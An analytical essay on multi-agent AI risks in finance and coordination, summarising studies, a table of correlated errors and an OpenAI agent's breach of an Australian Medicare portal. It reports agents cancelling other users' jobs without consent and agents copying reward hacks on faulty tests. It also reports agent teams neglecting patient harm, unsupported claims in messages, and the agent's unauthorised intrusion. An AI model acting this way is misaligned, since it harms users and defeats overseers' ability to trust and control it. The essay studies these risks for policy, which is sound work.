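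In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the coordinator scored 64%, separate agents that could talk 30%, and separate agents that couldn't talk 7%. Many agents never did anything. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 25% did in groups of sixteen.

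Some agents overstepped by canceling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. Those running on GPT models and on Qwen, a Chinese model, did this about four to seven times per run, while those running on Claude Opus 5 never did. The runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a supervisor who looked only at the total score would count it as an improvement, even though some users had lost work.

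Agents that exchanged messages did not always take account of each other. In another setting, agents placed a group order, such as a shared meal, and one user had a particular request. The agent placing the order had been sent that request in at least 94% of completed orders, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed orders with a check that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, 73% of these reruns honored the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Putting one agent in charge of payment did no better than rerunning the order unchanged. The check worked because every order had to pass through one system, which is also why a limit at Alder would work.

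Better instructions were enough in the clinic, where agents had to find urgent appointments in a full calendar and rebook the patients they displaced. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when each agent had instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on news from other callers and book before ending the call. The success rate with the coordinator was 84.3%.

The study had no human comparison, so sixteen researchers with no manager might also share a budget badly. A coordinator also isn't a realistic option for competitors, because two banks can't hand their trading to one shared agent without revealing their plans to each other and probably breaking antitrust law. The checks and instructions that improved results with separate agents are more relevant to them, because a platform or a regulator could require similar measures.

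### Copying and neglect in teams

A firm can carefully test an agent in isolation and still learn little about how it will behave around other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to pass a test.

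When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors, and none of the work was marked as accepted. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12%, compared with 30% without them.

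These rates don't describe AI agents in general. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, every agent followed the rule on a second problem. The agents also shared a workspace. Competing firms don't normally show each other their work, though they see some of each other's results, such as orders that an exchange has accepted. An agent might copy a dubious order because the exchange accepted it, but this experiment didn't test that.

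The result still poses a problem for rules that rely on testing before use, such as Article 17 of MiFID II. A firm that tested the OpenAI model on its own would have seen it cheat 7% of the time and might reasonably have approved it.

Agents in a team can also neglect a problem that one agent would have fixed. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the program had to catch at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each would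 cost $108,000, but the budget for all 100 was $100,000.

Teams tended to save money in ways that left patients worse off. With the most capable model, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With another model, it was only 1 point lower. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap between team and single agent was smallest for the most capable model, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a team that is safe at one task will be safe at another.

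Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffused responsibility. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, and when they noticed harm, they more often left it for another agent or explained it away. Across the models, the single agent's average advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers controlled for differences in testing, noticing and fixing. This evidence is decent, but the AI model that labeled these behaviors knew how each run had ended, and the explanation worked less well for the news task.

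Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to give one agent authority over the whole program's safety and have the manager write down what safety required. Britain's Senior Managers Regime does something similar for people inside a firm. But Alder can't appoint anyone with authority over Birch, the high-frequency firm on the other side of Ruth's trade, so this remedy is hardest to use between firms.

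### Do AI traders follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that language models followed the crowd less than people do. This is some evidence against the common worry that AI traders will all rush in the same direction. They repeated an earlier experiment on 32 financial professionals, with four language models in their place. The traders could buy or sell an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each received a private hint that was right 70% of the time and could see earlier trades. A trader was following the crowd, or herding, if it copied those trades regardless of its hint.

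The models followed their own hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models ignored their hints altogether in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for people, and when the models did so, they mostly traded against the crowd.

However, the models followed the crowd less partly because they failed to learn from other traders' decisions. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four of the six earlier traders sold. An agent with an unfavorable hint bought anyway, reasoning that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. It ignored that the sellers had probably received unfavorable hints too. When the researchers explained to the models when following others would be profitable, the models followed others much more often, in 47% of decisions in one version. Trading firms may well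 give their agents similar instructions to increase profits.

Simulations of longer-running markets are less reassuring. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language-model traders expected recent price movements to continue, as human investors often do, and this affected the market's stability. *Machine Spirits* (2026) reports that it is hard to predict whether such traders will produce a bubble. The outcome probably depends on whether an agent has a direct hint about an asset's value or must guess it from past prices.

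One of Hansen and Lee's side experiments suggests a different danger, that firms using the same model could all make the same mistake without copying one another. They changed the colors of the hints so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as before.

### The same error at many firms

Suppose many firms' agents estimate the value of a share, and each estimate is typically off by $1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel when the estimates are averaged, because some are too high and others too low. If the errors are positively correlated, part of the error remains however many firms there are. For *N* firms whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of the average estimate is $1 × √((1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*).

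| Number of firms | Independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | Partly shared errors (*ρ* = 0.5) | Identical errors (*ρ* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 10 | $0.32 | $0.74 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $0.71 | $1.00 |
| 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.71 | $1.00 |

If all 100 firms trade on their estimates, the share price will probably be much further from its true value in the middle column than in the first. But each firm's own error is $1 in every column, so a supervisor who tests firms one at a time couldn't tell the three cases apart.

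The middle column may be fairly realistic. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula. It tested seven language models on 64 invented market situations and measured how alike their trades were after removing the sensible response to a wrong price. By its figures, averaging over any number of models would remove only about half the variance of a single model's errors. More capable models behaved more alike, and having the same supplier made no detectable difference.

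If that is right, spreading business across several AI companies will protect the market less than one might expect. But the 21 pairs compared come from only seven models, and each model appears in six pairs, so they provide less independent evidence than 21 unrelated pairs would. The comparison also covered only pairs of different models, and two firms running the same model could still be much more alike than two firms using rival ones. Having several suppliers also still helps if one of them has an outage or issues a bad update.

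Acting alike isn't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market with one share, and the price followed the share's true value more closely as AI traders replaced random ones. They then showed every AI trader comments claiming that the available estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the error with random traders alone. This was a harsh test, because the comments all agreed and told the agents to trade on the lower figure, while real traders usually see conflicting news. Still, a false story on a widely read website could reach many firms' agents within minutes.

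Lee, one of the Federal Reserve economists who studied herding, has since worked on this problem with Nagaraj. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), they argue mathematically that monitoring can't remove the risk from a shared model, and that regulators would have to limit firms' dependence on any one model beforehand. Their strongest result concerns irreversible harm and assumes that no review can catch the harmful action in time. Their numbers are only illustrative. The argument applies better to leaked data than to mistaken share trades, which exchanges can sometimes cancel.

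### Who had to report the Medicare breach?

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and texts that the government gave to parliament.

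| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, which runs the portal, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| September 11 | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
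| September 15 | They confirm that the portal had a weakness | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been told | 92 |

OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, other personal information or passwords. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

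Australia seems to have had no rule that required an AI company to report such an incident, so OpenAI in effect chose when to report it and whom to tell. The country's general data-breach law requires the organization that holds the personal information to give notice, and only when serious harm is likely. If OpenAI's account is right, that duty didn't arise. If the agent had taken patient records, the duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which didn't know about the breach for 84 days.

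In November Albanese said that Australia would require AI companies to report breaches (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Australia to Mandate AI Breach Reporting, Create Regulator After OpenAI Breach*, 2026). The official recommendation is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

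Much will depend on when the time limit starts. If a company had 72 hours from discovering an incident to report it, OpenAI would have had to report this one by August 15, 26 days earlier than it did. But the rule wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI may not have known about it. To shorten those, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents.

The government is also considering an offense of failing to prevent such incidents. OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional, which would make it hard to prosecute under a law that requires intent. Liability under the new offense would depend instead on whether the company had taken proper precautions.

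The breach is only a partial example of the between-firms gap, because one company's agent harmed one public body and the harm didn't come from several firms' systems reacting to each other. But Services Australia didn't notice the harm, and OpenAI, which could trace it to its own agent and eventually did, had no clear duty to tell anyone. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Services Australia might never have found out.

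### How agents differ from trading programs

| Difference | How it widens the gap | How it narrows the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do general tasks | Harm can cross markets, industries and regulators | Hardly at all |
| People instruct them in ordinary language | One misleading text can influence many firms' agents | Investigators can read what an agent was told to do |
| Many firms share a few model suppliers | One fault can reach all of them | One supplier may be able to find and fix it for all of them |
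| They often have no common venue | Nobody can pause all of them | Hardly at all |
| They often act more slowly | Slow harm is easier to overlook | People have more time to step in |

The lack of a common venue probably matters most. In the 2010 flash crash, one exchange could pause all trading in the E-mini. Suppose instead that a false story about a bank leads agents to move 100,000 customers' savings elsewhere, each trying to protect its own customer. No exchange could pause those withdrawals. The bank could suspend them, but that might frighten everyone else.

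A model supplier could partly take the exchange's place. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by looking back through billions of agent runs, a record that no regulator has. A supplier can also suspend a model that is misbehaving. But that would let a private company stop work at thousands of firms. Stopping them all at once could cause its own crisis, much as trading firms did when they withdrew simultaneously in the flash crash. Suppliers also can't switch off models that firms run on their own computers.

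Talking in ordinary language could help agents avoid some accidents. Unlike the programs in the flash crash, agents can ask each other how much they still have to sell. But they can also use messages to collude or mislead. In Paliskara and colleagues' study of group orders, more than half of the runs with separate Claude agents included an unsupported claim about a person.

The main reason for optimism is that agents act more slowly. If a harmful pattern builds up over weeks, a regulator has time to collect records from several firms and intervene, though the Medicare breach shows that this time helps only if someone is watching.

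### How much firms delegate today

Hansen and Lee cite a survey in which the share of US workers using language models rose from 30% at the end of 2024 to 45% by mid-2025. Such a survey counts as users both people who ask a chatbot to shorten an email and people who let an agent place orders, so it is weak evidence of how much workers let AI decide.

Delegation to agents is most advanced in software. Paliskara and colleagues cite a February 2026 projection that Anthropic's coding agent would write more than 20% of the changes to public code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, by the end of the year. Programmers already share code and computers with other people's agents, so the problems in the experiments could appear in software first.

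Finance seems to be at an earlier stage. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes a move from systems that produce trading signals to systems that also interpret information, build strategies and help carry out trades, which is still short of deciding on trades alone. No public count seems to exist of how many retail customers let outside agents trade for them, or how many professional firms let a language model trade without approval. High-frequency firms have little reason to switch to language models, which are far too slow to compete with their existing programs.

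The lack of known accidents is weak evidence that agents are safe together, because there may not yet be enough of them trading to cause one. Regulators could prepare by requiring brokers to record the model and version used for each agent's order. When a supplier updated a model, regulators could then check whether the firms using it began to trade more alike than other firms did.
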